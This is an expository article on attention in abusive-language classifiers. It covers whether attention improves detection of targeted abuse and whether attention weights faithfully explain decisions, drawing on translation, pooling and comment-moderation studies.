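# Attention in abusive-language classifiers: whether it helps them find targeted abuse, and whether its weights explain their decisions

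## Abuse classifiers, targeted abuse and the two claims about attention

An abuse classifier is a program that scores how likely a piece of text, such as a comment under a news article, is to be abusive. Abusive language covers insults, threats, harassment, hate speech and anything else that a moderation scheme labels as abuse. Modern classifiers are neural networks, and many contain attention, a layer that gives each word of a text a weight before the network classifies it. Researchers make two claims for attention in abuse detection. The first is that it makes classifiers more accurate and better at handling new text. The second is that its weights show which words a decision depends on. If the second claim is true, a moderator can see why the classifier flagged a comment by looking at the heavily weighted words.

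### From a comment to a score

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, which all work in much the same way. A website sends in a text, and the service returns confidence scores for several categories of abuse. The website's operator chooses the threshold above which a score counts and decides what happens next. Some operators delete texts automatically, some show the score to a human moderator, and some pass on only the texts that score close to the threshold. One of the five services, Perspective, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. It is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

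Part of this work is moving to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Meta announced such plans in March 2026, according to *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a notice from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Smaller networks remain in use, largely because of cost. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) regards the expense of running a large language model on every incoming post as a serious obstacle, and uses a compact network instead. *xList-Hate* (2026) treats compact networks as the standard basis for hate speech classifiers trained on labelled examples, and *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) uses four of them because they run locally on modest hardware.

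The classifier first cuts a text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, so a rare or misspelt word may become several tokens. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. At this stage, "awful" has the same vector in every sentence. The encoder then produces a new vector at each position, called the hidden state, which also carries information about the surrounding tokens. In "their politicians are awful", the hidden state at "awful" may well carry information about the politicians. Recurrent encoders gather this context by processing the text in order, often once in each direction. Transformer encoders, of which BERT is the best known, let every position draw on all the others at once.

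A text of thirty tokens now has thirty hidden states, and the network needs one vector to classify. Pooling is the step that combines them. It can take the last hidden state, the mean, the maximum at each coordinate, or a weighted sum, and additive attention is a way of computing the weights for such a sum. Ren and colleagues use a common shortcut for transformers: a special marker opens every text, and its hidden state, 768 numbers long, stands for the whole. If h is the pooled vector, the last layer computes z = Wh + b, where training sets the numbers in W and b and z holds one raw score per class. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into probabilities,

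p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Raw scores of 2 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive" give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

### Targeted abuse

Targeted abuse is abuse aimed at a person, a group or another entity, as opposed to swearing aimed at no one. Most research on abuse detection concerns targeted abuse, according to the survey *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020). The usual labelling scheme comes from the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), which Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) presented in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*. Crowd workers labelled 14,100 English tweets at three levels. Only tweets labelled offensive at level A go on to level B, and only those labelled targeted at level B go on to level C.

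| Level | Question | Labels, with number of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is the tweet offensive? | not offensive (9,460), offensive (4,640) |
| B | Does the offence have a target? | targeted (4,089), untargeted (551) |
| C | Who or what is the target? | individual (2,507), group (1,152), other (430) |

"He is so generous with his offers" is labelled not offensive at level A. Any swear word, even a harmless one, makes a tweet offensive at that level, so "Oh shit stay safe!!" is labelled offensive, then untargeted at level B. "What is wrong with these idiots?" is labelled targeted at level B and "group" at level C. The level C label "other" covers organisations, events and issues.

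People find the later levels harder. In *SemEval-2020 Task 12*, Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) labelled new English tweets by the same scheme. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.988 at level A to 0.818 at level B and 0.630 at level C. Some tweets attacked more than one kind of target, but the annotators had to choose a single label.

OLID's scheme grew out of a typology in *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which classifies abusive language in two ways. First, abuse is directed if it goes to a specific individual or entity, whom the writer names, tags or calls "you", and generalised if it goes to a whole category of people, such as an ethnic group. Both count as targeted abuse here, since each has a target. Second, abuse is explicit if it is unmistakable on its face, often because of a slur, and implicit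 if it is obscured by sarcasm, ambiguous words or euphemism. Implicit abuse may contain no word that a filter could catch. One of the paper's examples is gushing praise of someone's intelligence, posted in reply to a beauty pageant contestant who had just fumbled an answer. A milder example, from *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), is "Someone of your background must find this task challenging".

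Even when a text contains a swear word, the word rarely shows who the target is. Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Based Offensive Language Identification*, give the example "Canadians are very friendly, but their politicians are shit." A list of bad words would find only the last word, and only the grammar shows that the target is the politicians and not Canadians in general. They also marked targets and offensive expressions in about 4,700 tweets and judged 31 per cent of the target-expression combinations harmless, including one in a tweet that swears in praise of a television series. Waseem and colleagues therefore advise builders of classifiers to use names, user mentions and the links between pronouns and the people they refer to.

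Classifiers can mistake abuse of an individual for hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests them on short sentences in which nearly identical wording calls for different labels. It defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of people for belonging to one, so "You make me sick", said to an individual, is abusive but not hateful. Two BERT classifiers correctly labelled only 27.7 and 55.4 per cent of 65 such sentences "not hateful", though they were right about nine times in ten on the matching hateful sentences, which name a group. The hostile wording seems to have determined many of these labels whether or not a group was named. A group's name could also lead the classifiers to label a sentence hateful when it contained no hostility. On friendly statements such as "I love" followed by the name of a group, they were right 21.7 and 52.9 per cent of the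 time.

A partial counterexample comes from the 2019 competition on OLID, described in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019), where a system of keyword rules came first at telling targeted from untargeted offence. But the test set had only 27 untargeted tweets, and deciding whether a target exists is easier than identifying it.

### Measuring whether the classifier is right

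Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. It overstates a classifier's performance when one label is much more common than the other. Of the 860 tweets in OLID's test set, 620 are not offensive, so a program that always answers "not offensive" reaches 72 per cent accuracy without detecting any offensive tweets. Macro F1 corrects for this by taking the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. A label's F1 score combines precision, the share of its predictions that are right, with recall, the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. The same program gets an F1 of 0.84 on "not offensive" and 0 on "offensive", so its macro F1 is 0.42.

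AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen abusive text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can be much higher than accuracy. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written implicit hate, Hartmann and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.829 for Perspective but an accuracy of 61.6 per cent. At the threshold they used, the service missed three quarters of the hateful texts and flagged almost none of the harmless ones. It ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the hate. Attention may therefore improve a classifier on one of these measures without improving it on the others.

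### Faithfulness and plausibility

A moderator cannot learn from any of the three measures why a classifier flagged a given comment. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers often treat as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation.

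Suppose a classifier gives the comment "@mod_team only idiots would defend this ruling" a score of 0.94, and the screen highlights "idiots", which any moderator would accept as the reason. Suppose also that nearly every comment addressed to the moderators in the training data happened to be labelled "abusive". Deleting "idiots" lowers the score only to 0.92, but deleting "@mod_team" instead lowers it to 0.15. The highlight is plausible but unfaithful, because the score depends mainly on "@mod_team". A moderator also couldn't tell from the highlight that the classifier would probably flag "@mod_team thanks for the quick reply".

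Leave-one-out deletes words like this, one token at a time, then runs the classifier again and takes the change in the score as that token's importance. Gradient importance is the size of the derivative of the score with respect to a token's input vector, or roughly how fast the score would move if that vector changed a little. Both are forms of input attribution and measure a token's effect on the output, which an attention weight by itself does not. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that highlighting words as an explanation assumes that the parts of a text contribute independently. A comment with two insults, either of which would be enough for a high score, breaks that assumption. Deleting either one leaves the score high, so leave-one-out rates both as unimportant.

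Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether a highlight looks right cannot establish faithfulness, because nobody can see the model's reasoning to compare it with. They think the worst outcome may be an explanation that is convincing but misleading, for instance when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and texts.

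### Two claims that can come apart

To test whether attention improves a classifier, a researcher trains the same network with and without the attention layer and counts the errors each version makes on held-out text, preferably including text from other platforms. A researcher can test whether attention weights explain a classifier's decisions by examining how the weights relate to the output in a single trained network, without knowing whether attention improved that network.

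Attention could improve a classifier even if its weights do not explain the classifier's decisions. The layer might raise macro F1 by several points because a weighted sum preserves more of a long comment than a mean does. But a large weight at "idiots" applies to a hidden state that may also carry information from "@mod_team", so the weight may not show which word mattered. The weights could also be informative without attention improving accuracy. In a simple network whose hidden states each reflect only their own word, a word with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the pooled vector, and deleting it barely changes the score. The weights are then a fair guide at least to what the classifier ignored, but the network may still make as many mistakes as one that takes the mean.

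The claim that attention explains a classifier's decisions is often made without being tested. *MUTED* (Tillmann, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that colours the words of an offensive sentence by attention. The tool takes the weights that the opening marker gives to each token in a transformer's last layer, averages them across attention heads, and gives each word the highest value among its pieces. Tillmann and colleagues describe the top-scoring tokens as, intuitively, the ones that contribute most to the decision. They measured how well the tool's output overlapped with passages that people had marked as toxic, and their own classifier reached an F1 of 0.51, against 0.08 for random marking. This supports the plausibility of the explanations but doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the coloured words.

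Some researchers hold that attention both helps a classifier find abuse and shows the reasons for its decisions. Others argue that the weights do not explain predictions, whether or not attention improves accuracy. A third group holds that the weights can explain predictions under stated conditions, which depend on the model, the task and what an explanation is required to do. Others would explain predictions without attention, by measuring each word's importance directly with leave-one-out, gradients or a related method.

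## How additive attention works and what it showed in translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced additive attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* to improve the translation of long sentences. In neural translation systems at the time, an encoder processed the source sentence word by word and passed on a single fixed-size vector, often its last hidden state, from which a decoder produced the translation. Earlier work had found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences got longer, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that one vector could not hold all the information in a long sentence. They instead kept all of the encoder's hidden states and had the decoder compute a new combination of them for each word of the translation.

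### From scores to a weighted sum

Suppose the system is about to produce the i-th word of a French translation. Write h_1, h_2 and so on for the encoder's hidden states, one per English word, and s_(i−1) for the decoder's own hidden state, which reflects the French words produced so far. A small neural network first gives each English position j a score:

e_ij = vᵀ tanh(W s_(i−1) + U h_j).

The matrices W and U turn the two hidden states into vectors of equal length, and the network adds these together, which is why the method is called additive. The function tanh squeezes each coordinate of the sum into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by the vector v reduces the result to one number. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

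α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik).

The last step is the weighted sum c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, which Bahdanau and colleagues call the context vector. The decoder uses this vector, its previous state and the previous French word to compute its next state and choose the next word.

In later terminology, the decoder state is the query. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, compare a query to a question, a request for the information the current step needs. The query makes the weights change from one French word to the next. Without the term W s_(i−1), each English word would get the same score and the decoder would receive the same vector at every step.

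Training adjusts W, U and v along with the rest of the system, solely to make the correct translation more probable. The training data doesn't mark which English word goes with which French one. Because v starts at zero, every score is initially 0, every weight is equal, and the context vector is the mean of the hidden states. The network learns any departure from that mean because it improves the translations.

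### The evidence from translation

Bahdanau and colleagues trained English-to-French systems on 348 million words of selected parallel text and tested them on 3,003 sentences from news articles. They trained one system with attention and one without on sentences of up to 30 words, then did the same with sentences of up to 50. All the systems had a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and treated every other word as unknown.

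Their measure was BLEU, which compares a system's translation with a human one. It counts how many of the system's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the human version, and penalises translations that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. For comparison, the table includes Moses, a conventional system that works with a large stock of translated phrases.

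| System | Longest training sentence | BLEU, all test sentences | BLEU, sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 words | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

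Attention added between 7 and 9 BLEU points, and the system with attention trained only on the shorter sentences beat the system without attention trained on the longer ones. The results by sentence length fit the explanation Bahdanau and colleagues had started from. Without attention, BLEU fell steeply as sentences grew. The system with attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no such drop, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, the system without attention turned "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital" into the French for "based on his state of health", while the system with attention translated the phrase correctly.

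The comparison does not isolate attention, however, because the encoders also differed. The encoder without attention processed the sentence in one direction, with 1,000 units, and the encoder with attention processed it in both directions, with 1,000 units for each. Some of the gain in BLEU may therefore come from the better encoder. The results by length are stronger evidence for attention itself, since a two-way encoder limited to a single vector would presumably have run into the same problem with long sentences. Extra training does not explain the gain, because in about the same number of hours, the 50-word system with attention went through its training data 2.2 times and the one without went through it 4.5 times.

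### What the alignment pictures show

The weights α_ij form a grid, with a row for each French word and a column for each English one. Bahdanau and colleagues printed four of these grids as pictures in which larger weights are brighter. They chose one sentence and drew the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown words. Most of the bright squares lie along the diagonal, as expected for two languages with similar word order, but they leave it where the order differs. For example, when "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", and the weights for the next two words move backwards through the English phrase. When "the man" becomes "l'homme", the weights for "l'" cover both "the" and "man", which makes sense because a French article depends on the noun that follows.

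This is evidence of plausibility, since a reader who knows both languages can see that the weights link corresponding words. The match is impressive because the system received no such correspondences in training. But Bahdanau and colleagues did not test faithfulness. They did not delete "Area" to see whether "zone" disappeared, or change the weights to see whether the translation changed. They describe a weight as the importance of a hidden state, but the hidden state at "Area" may also have carried information about "Economic".

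### Replacing the decoder state

A classifier has no decoder. It produces one label, so there is no partly finished output to supply a query, as Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deeper Attention to Abusive User Content Moderation*, point out. The usual solution comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, who classified reviews and answers to questions. Their score for the hidden state at position j is

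e_j = vᵀ tanh(W h_j + b),

and the softmax and the weighted sum are as before. This is the translation formula with the decoder state replaced by a constant, b. Yang and colleagues call v a context vector, which is confusing, because in the translation paper that name belongs to the weighted sum. They describe v as a fixed query that asks which words are informative. It starts at random and changes during training like any other part of the network. If v were all zeros, the weights would be equal and the layer would take the mean.

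Other papers describe the same layer as a scoring network without a query, but the difference is mostly in wording. A scoring network with one hidden layer performs the calculation above, with v as its output weights, and the network of Pavlopoulos and colleagues only adds more layers. *Pay "Attention" to Your Context when Classifying Abusive Language* (Chakrabarty, Gupta and Muresan, 2019) compares attention with v to attention that puts the output of the tanh straight into the softmax. The second version gives one weight per token only if that output is a single number, which must lie between −1 and 1. No token can then get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another, so this version cannot concentrate on one word in a long text.

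With either formula, the query is the same for every comment, so two comments get different weights only because their hidden states differ. A classifier of targeted abuse may need both the insult and the words that identify the target, and a single v would have to give high scores to both. Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when should you pool?*, suspect that one query is too few when there are many classes. They computed a separate query for each text from the maximum of its hidden states. With 1,000 training examples, this raised accuracy at sorting Yahoo answers into ten topics from 47.3 to 51.8 per cent.

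### How much of the translation evidence carries over

Attention solved the translation problem by removing the need to compress the source sentence into a single vector. A classifier with attention still has this bottleneck, because it uses one set of weights to add up the hidden states and classifies the resulting vector. Attention only changes what goes into that vector. The bottleneck is much less severe in abuse classification, though, because the classifier only needs enough information to choose between a few labels, while a translation has to reproduce everything in the source sentence. Length matters less to this difference than one might expect, since the median comment has 25 tokens in the Greek sports comments that Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected and 38 in their Wikipedia data, and Bahdanau and colleagues put most sentences in translation at 15 to 40 words. The gain of 7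 to 9 BLEU points in translation therefore doesn't indicate how much attention will help an abuse classifier.

The direct connection between the output and every position in the text does carry over to classification. In a network that uses only the last hidden state, information from an early word must pass through every later step, where it can be lost. A weighted sum avoids this, but so does a plain mean, so this is an argument for pooling in general as much as for attention.

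Of the translation results, the alignment pictures apply least to abuse classification. "Zone" has a counterpart in the English sentence, so anyone who knows both languages can check whether the weight falls on it. The label "abusive" does not translate any word in the comment. People can mark the words they consider abusive, but a match with those marks would show only that the weights are plausible.

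Yang and colleagues nevertheless made the second claim for classification too, writing that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision. Their evidence was again visual. In restaurant reviews, "good" tended to get low weights when the reviewer gave one star and higher weights as the rating rose, while "bad" showed the opposite pattern, so a word's weight evidently depends on its context. In the coloured reviews, the strongest colours were on words such as "delicious" and "terrible". Yang and colleagues did not test whether the predicted rating depended on the coloured words.

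### One abusive phrase in a long comment

Suppose the scoring network gives the first three tokens of the comment "you are an idiot" a score of 0 and "idiot" a score of 2. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) ≈ 7.39, the weight of "idiot" is 7.39 / (3 + 7.39) ≈ 0.71. Mean pooling would give it 0.25. In a 40-token comment where "idiot" still scores 2 and the other 39 tokens score 0, its weight is 7.39 / (39 + 7.39) ≈ 0.16, compared with 0.025 under mean pooling.

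Attention multiplies the abusive word's share of the weight by 2.8 in the short comment and by 6.4 in the long one. If attention improves abuse classifiers, the improvement should therefore be largest for long comments with a single abusive phrase, where averaging dilutes the phrase most. But even with attention, 84 per cent of the weight in the long comment is on harmless tokens. For "idiot" to have the same weight there as in the short comment, 0.71, it would need a score of about 4.6. In a comment of 400 tokens, it would need about 6.9. The required score rises by 2.3 with each tenfold increase in length.

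Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove the general rule. If the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds δ, no weight among n tokens can exceed exp(δ)/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. They also trained a small attention network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its weights concentrated on the right item in sets of that size but spread out as the sets grew larger. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) calls the effect attention fading and proposes a softmax that accounts for the number of tokens.

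This limit probably doesn't constrain attention much in ordinary comments. In the language model Gemma 2B, Veličković and colleagues measured an average gap of 5.7 between the highest and lowest scores, and exp(5.7) is about 300. With that gap, one token out of 40 can still receive most of the weight. The risk is greater for a classifier trained on short comments and then used on much longer ones, because its scores may be only as far apart as the short comments required.

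Fading also affects the use of weights as explanations, because weights from comments of different lengths are not on the same scale. "Idiot" has the largest weight in both comments, but a screen that highlights every word with a weight above 0.5 would mark it in the short comment and nothing in the long one.

A theoretical result supports the idea that attention suits long texts with a weak, local signal. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, study artificial sequences of L random vectors. In the positive examples, a few vectors at unpredictable positions also contain a fixed signal, which the classifier has to detect. Averaging divides the signal by about L but the random noise only by √L, so the signal gets lost. To classify very long sequences perfectly, mean pooling needs a signal whose strength grows faster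 than √L, while a strength that stays above √(2 log L) is enough for attention. Going from 40 tokens to 400 multiplies √L by 3.2 and √(2 log L) by less than 1.3. The result describes the best possible settings of each classifier, and it assumes that the vectors are independent of each other, whereas the words of a comment are not. Hidden states that already carry information about nearby words would spread an insult over several positions, so averaging would weaken its signal less.

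### Attention compared with other kinds of pooling

Experiments on real text partly confirm the prediction. Yang and colleagues trained the same network with mean, maximum and attention pooling on six datasets. Attention was the most accurate on all six, beating mean pooling by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. The gain was largest on film reviews averaging 326 words (49.4 against 47.8 per cent) and smallest on two datasets averaging about 100 words. On three sets of restaurant reviews averaging just over 150 words, it was between 1.1 and 1.2 points. These results only suggest that attention helps more with longer texts, because the datasets differ in other ways too, and Yang and colleagues give one figure for each network without the spread between runs.

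Maini and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained recurrent classifiers on film reviews of more than 100 words, then trained them again on the same reviews with random Wikipedia sentences added before and after, so that two thirds of the text was irrelevant. Their attention scores each hidden state by multiplying it with a learned query instead of using the small network, but the softmax and the weighted sum are the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

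| Pooling | 1,000 reviews | 1,000 reviews, buried | 10,000 reviews | 10,000 reviews, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final states only) | 64.7 | 49.6 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Mean | 73.0 | 69.8 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| Maximum | 69.0 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 |
| Attention | 75.7 | 75.0 | 89.0 | 86.7 |

Adding Wikipedia sentences around each review widened attention's lead over the mean from 2.7 to 5.2 points with 1,000 reviews and from 1.9 to 2.6 with 10,000. The lead also widened on texts of under 100 words, which are closer to comments. On short Yahoo answers, with 10,000 training examples, attention scored 43.1 per cent and the mean 43.0 without the Wikipedia sentences, and 37.6 and 32.8 with them. So attention may add almost nothing on short comments that are abusive throughout, but several points where the abuse is a small part of the text.

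Without pooling, shown in the first row of the table, the classifier did no better than guessing on buried reviews, even with 10,000 of them. Maini and colleagues traced this to the training signal that adjusts the network, which almost vanished before it reached the middle of a long text. All forms of pooling prevented that. In the last column, attention scores 36 points higher than no pooling, and the mean alone gains 34 of those points. A study that compares attention only with a network using its final hidden state will therefore attribute to attention gains that a simple average would also have produced.

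Attention doesn't always beat the simpler methods. In *Error Understanding in Program Code* (2026), which classifies mistakes in computer programs, maximum pooling beat both attention and the mean in all five runs, with an F1 score 0.011 above attention's. Maximum pooling shares one of attention's advantages, that a strong value at one position does not shrink as the text gets longer. In *Augmenting Interviewer Judgments of Patient Experience with Automatic Language Analysis* (2026), a recurrent network's predictions correlated with the true scores at an average of 0.270 under mean pooling and 0.254 under attention. That difference is small compared with the variation between the 40 runs, but it gives no reason to prefer attention.

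The choice of pooling method seems to matter less for pretrained transformers, because every position has already drawn on all the others. Maini and colleagues found differences of only about 0.2 points between pooling methods on film reviews. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling methods across several pretrained models, using a more elaborate form of attention pooling. In classifying tweets, attention and mean pooling scored almost the same with BERT (69.5 and 69.3 per cent), and attention led by about two points with GPT-2. With two much larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, attention fell to 46.6 and 55.9 per cent, while mean pooling stayed at about 67. The attention results for those two models also varied widely, which suggests that the extra layer was hard to train.

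## The case that attention helps a classifier find abuse

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups added attention to recurrent abuse classifiers and concluded that it helped. Abuse often occupies a few words of a longer comment, and whether those words are abusive depends on the words around them. Attention scores each word in its context and can give the abusive ones most of the weight. Because the classifier already computes these weights, a moderator can also see the suspicious words highlighted, even though nobody marked such words in the training data.

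The results behind this argument are now mostly of historical interest because they come from recurrent networks trained before pretrained transformers became the usual encoder for this task. The argument is still current. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) calls attention an "intuitive window" into a classifier's decisions. Its example is a heat map of a comment complaining about remarks with a "holier-than-thou aura", and those words have the largest weights.

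### How much of a comment is abusive

Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions*, asked crowd workers to mark the toxic passages in about 11,000 English comments that earlier workers had judged toxic. Three people read each comment, and a passage counted if at least two marked it. The average comment was 208 characters long, and the average passage was 7, about one word. In the vast majority of comments, the marked passages covered less than a fifth of the text, which is consistent with the assumption behind the argument for attention.

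But about 5,000 of the comments had no passage that two people agreed on. Sometimes the workers disagreed about whether the comment was toxic at all, and sometimes the toxicity came from the message as a whole. "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture" is hostile to a group of people, but no single word in it is hostile. Other comments are abusive throughout. In the YouTube data of *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021), 43.4 per cent of abusive comments mixed abusive and harmless content, so the rest presumably contained little that a classifier needed to ignore.

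### Greek news comments and Wikipedia discussions

Pavlopoulos and colleagues ran the first large test in 2017. Their main dataset was 1.6 million comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports news portal, whose moderators had rejected about a third of them. They trained classifiers on either 100,000 or 1.45 million of these comments and tested them on 29,700 later ones. They also used about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowd workers had judged whether each of the Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack.

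Their plain network reads a comment from left to right and classifies its last hidden state, which is 128 numbers long. The attention version classifies a weighted sum of all the hidden states instead. A four-layer network scores each hidden state h_j:

a_1 = ReLU(W_1 h_j + b_1), a_2 = ReLU(W_2 a_1 + b_2), a_3 = ReLU(W_3 a_2 + b_3), e_j = W_4 a_3 + b_4.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the last layer reduces the result to a single score, which goes into the softmax as before. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues tuned the number of layers, four worked best.

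A companion workshop paper, *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017), adds versions that give every token equal weight, and versions that skip the recurrent network and pool the word vectors directly. It also adds a second Wikipedia dataset, labelled for toxicity. The word list in the last row scores each word by the share of training comments containing it that were rejected, and gives a comment the score of its highest-scoring word. The figures are AUC multiplied by 100.

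| What the classifier uses | Gazzetta, 100,000 training comments | Gazzetta, 1.45 million | Wikipedia attacks | Wikipedia toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 75.10 | 79.41 | 97.71 | 98.42 |
| Hidden states, attention | 76.15 | 79.58 | 97.68 | 98.38 |
| Hidden states, mean | 74.01 | 77.76 | 92.85 | 95.04 |
| Word vectors, attention | 74.96 | 78.64 | 97.06 | 97.94 |
| Word vectors, mean | 73.82 | 76.85 | 92.81 | 94.61 |
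| Word list | 61.59 | 67.06 | 92.91 | 93.95 |

With 100,000 training comments, attention raised AUC by 1.05 points over using the last hidden state. With 1.45 million comments the gain shrank to 0.17 points, and on Wikipedia attention made the results very slightly worse. There was little left to gain on Wikipedia, where both versions of the network matched the combined judgement of about seven human annotators in a separate test on 8,000 comments.

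Random variation between training runs could account for a gain of 0.17. In *Improved Abusive Comment Moderation with User Embeddings* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and colleagues, 2017), the same group trained the plain network three more times on the 1.45 million comments. Its AUC on the same test comments averaged 79.24, with a standard error of 0.05. That is 0.17 below the 79.41 in the table, a difference as large as the gain from attention. The follow-up paper omits the attention version "to save space", so it doesn't show how much that version's results vary.

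The 1.05-point gain is harder to attribute to chance, although the gain was only 0.44 points on a second set of 29,700 comments, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues used for development. Networks with attention scored higher on all four sets of Gazzetta comments at both training sizes. This is weaker evidence than eight separate wins would be, because the same trained networks produced the results on all four sets. The gain shrank with more training data on other comments, but on 1,500 comments that five annotators had labelled afresh, it grew from 0.14 points with the smaller training set to 0.52 with the larger one. The results therefore don't establish that a network with enough data learns to carry an abusive phrase through to its last hidden state and no longer needs attention.

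Information about the writer helped much more than attention. When the follow-up paper gave the network a learned vector for each frequent commenter, AUC rose from 79.24 to 80.71. One comment, translated from Greek, consisted only of "Ooooh, down to Pireaus...", the beginning of an abusive slogan. The network gave it a rejection probability of 0.34 without the writer's vector and 0.72 with it, because moderators had rejected many of that person's earlier comments. Attention could hardly have helped, since the comment contains no abusive word to weight.

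### Whether pooling alone explains the gain

The comparison with the last hidden state doesn't show whether the weights matter or whether any pooling over all the hidden states would have done as well. In the companion paper, averaging the hidden states gave worse results than using the last one on every test set, which largely rules out averaging as the explanation. Maini and colleagues found the opposite with film reviews buried in irrelevant text, where averaging produced almost all of the improvement. Gazzetta's comments are much shorter than those reviews, so the last hidden state has probably lost less information by the end of the comment.

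The results also fit the idea that averaging dilutes abuse. Attention beat averaging by 1.8 points on Gazzetta with the larger training set and by 4.8 points on the Wikipedia attacks, where comments are longer. Without the recurrent network, when each vector represents only its own word, attention still beat averaging by 1.8 and 4.3 points and came within about a point of the full network.

The companion paper probably makes the mean look worse than it is, though. To save time, its authors reused the attention version's settings for the equal-weight network instead of tuning it separately. On the Wikipedia attacks, that network scored slightly below the word list, which is surprisingly poor for a network that takes word order into account. The paper also didn't test the recurrent network with maximum pooling, which avoids dilution too.

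### Highlights at no extra cost

Pavlopoulos and colleagues intended the highlights for comments that the classifier is unsure about. The classifier accepts comments with a low rejection probability, rejects those with a high one, and sends the rest to a moderator. The moderators choose what share they can check by hand. When the classifier handled about half of the Gazzetta comments by itself, at least 85 per cent of its acceptances and of its rejections were correct. For the other half, highlighted words might help a moderator decide faster.

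To test the highlights, Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five annotators mark suspicious words and phrases in the 1,500 relabelled comments. They dropped the comments in which nobody had marked anything, which left 841 comments with a total of 40,572 tokens, 13,146 of them marked by at least one annotator. Each token's suspiciousness score was the share of annotators who had marked it, so a token marked by three of the five scored 0.6. They correlated these scores with the attention weights, the word list's scores and random numbers.

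The attention weights had the highest correlation with the human scores on both accepted and rejected comments. This held for rank correlation, which uses only the order of the tokens, and for linear correlation, which also uses the sizes of the scores. The word list ranked the tokens reasonably well but had a much lower linear correlation. This may be partly because the test passed the list's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, through a softmax. After that, no token can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another in the same comment, so a token's final score depends heavily on the length of the comment, which has little to do with how suspicious the word is.

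The result is good evidence of plausibility, especially since the annotators agreed only moderately on what to mark. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also write that attention in effect detects the words that most affect the decision, but they did not test its faithfulness. The annotators' marks were also not always reasons to reject a comment, since a majority of annotators had accepted 515 of the 841 comments.

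In 2022, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested the highlights again on their 11,000 toxic comments. They trained a recurrent classifier with attention on labels for whole comments, then highlighted the tokens whose weight exceeded a cutoff. Its F1 score against the marked passages was 57.7 per cent. A similar network trained on marked passages scored 58.9, so the attention classifier did nearly as well without them. Training it on 80,000 more labelled comments raised its score to 58.8. The best system, a transformer trained on marked passages, scored 63.0.

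These scores overstate how well the systems did, because a system gets full marks for highlighting nothing in a comment without an agreed passage, and about 45 per cent of the comments were of this kind. A program that never highlighted anything would therefore score about 45. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also needed some comments with marked passages to choose the cutoff for highlighting.

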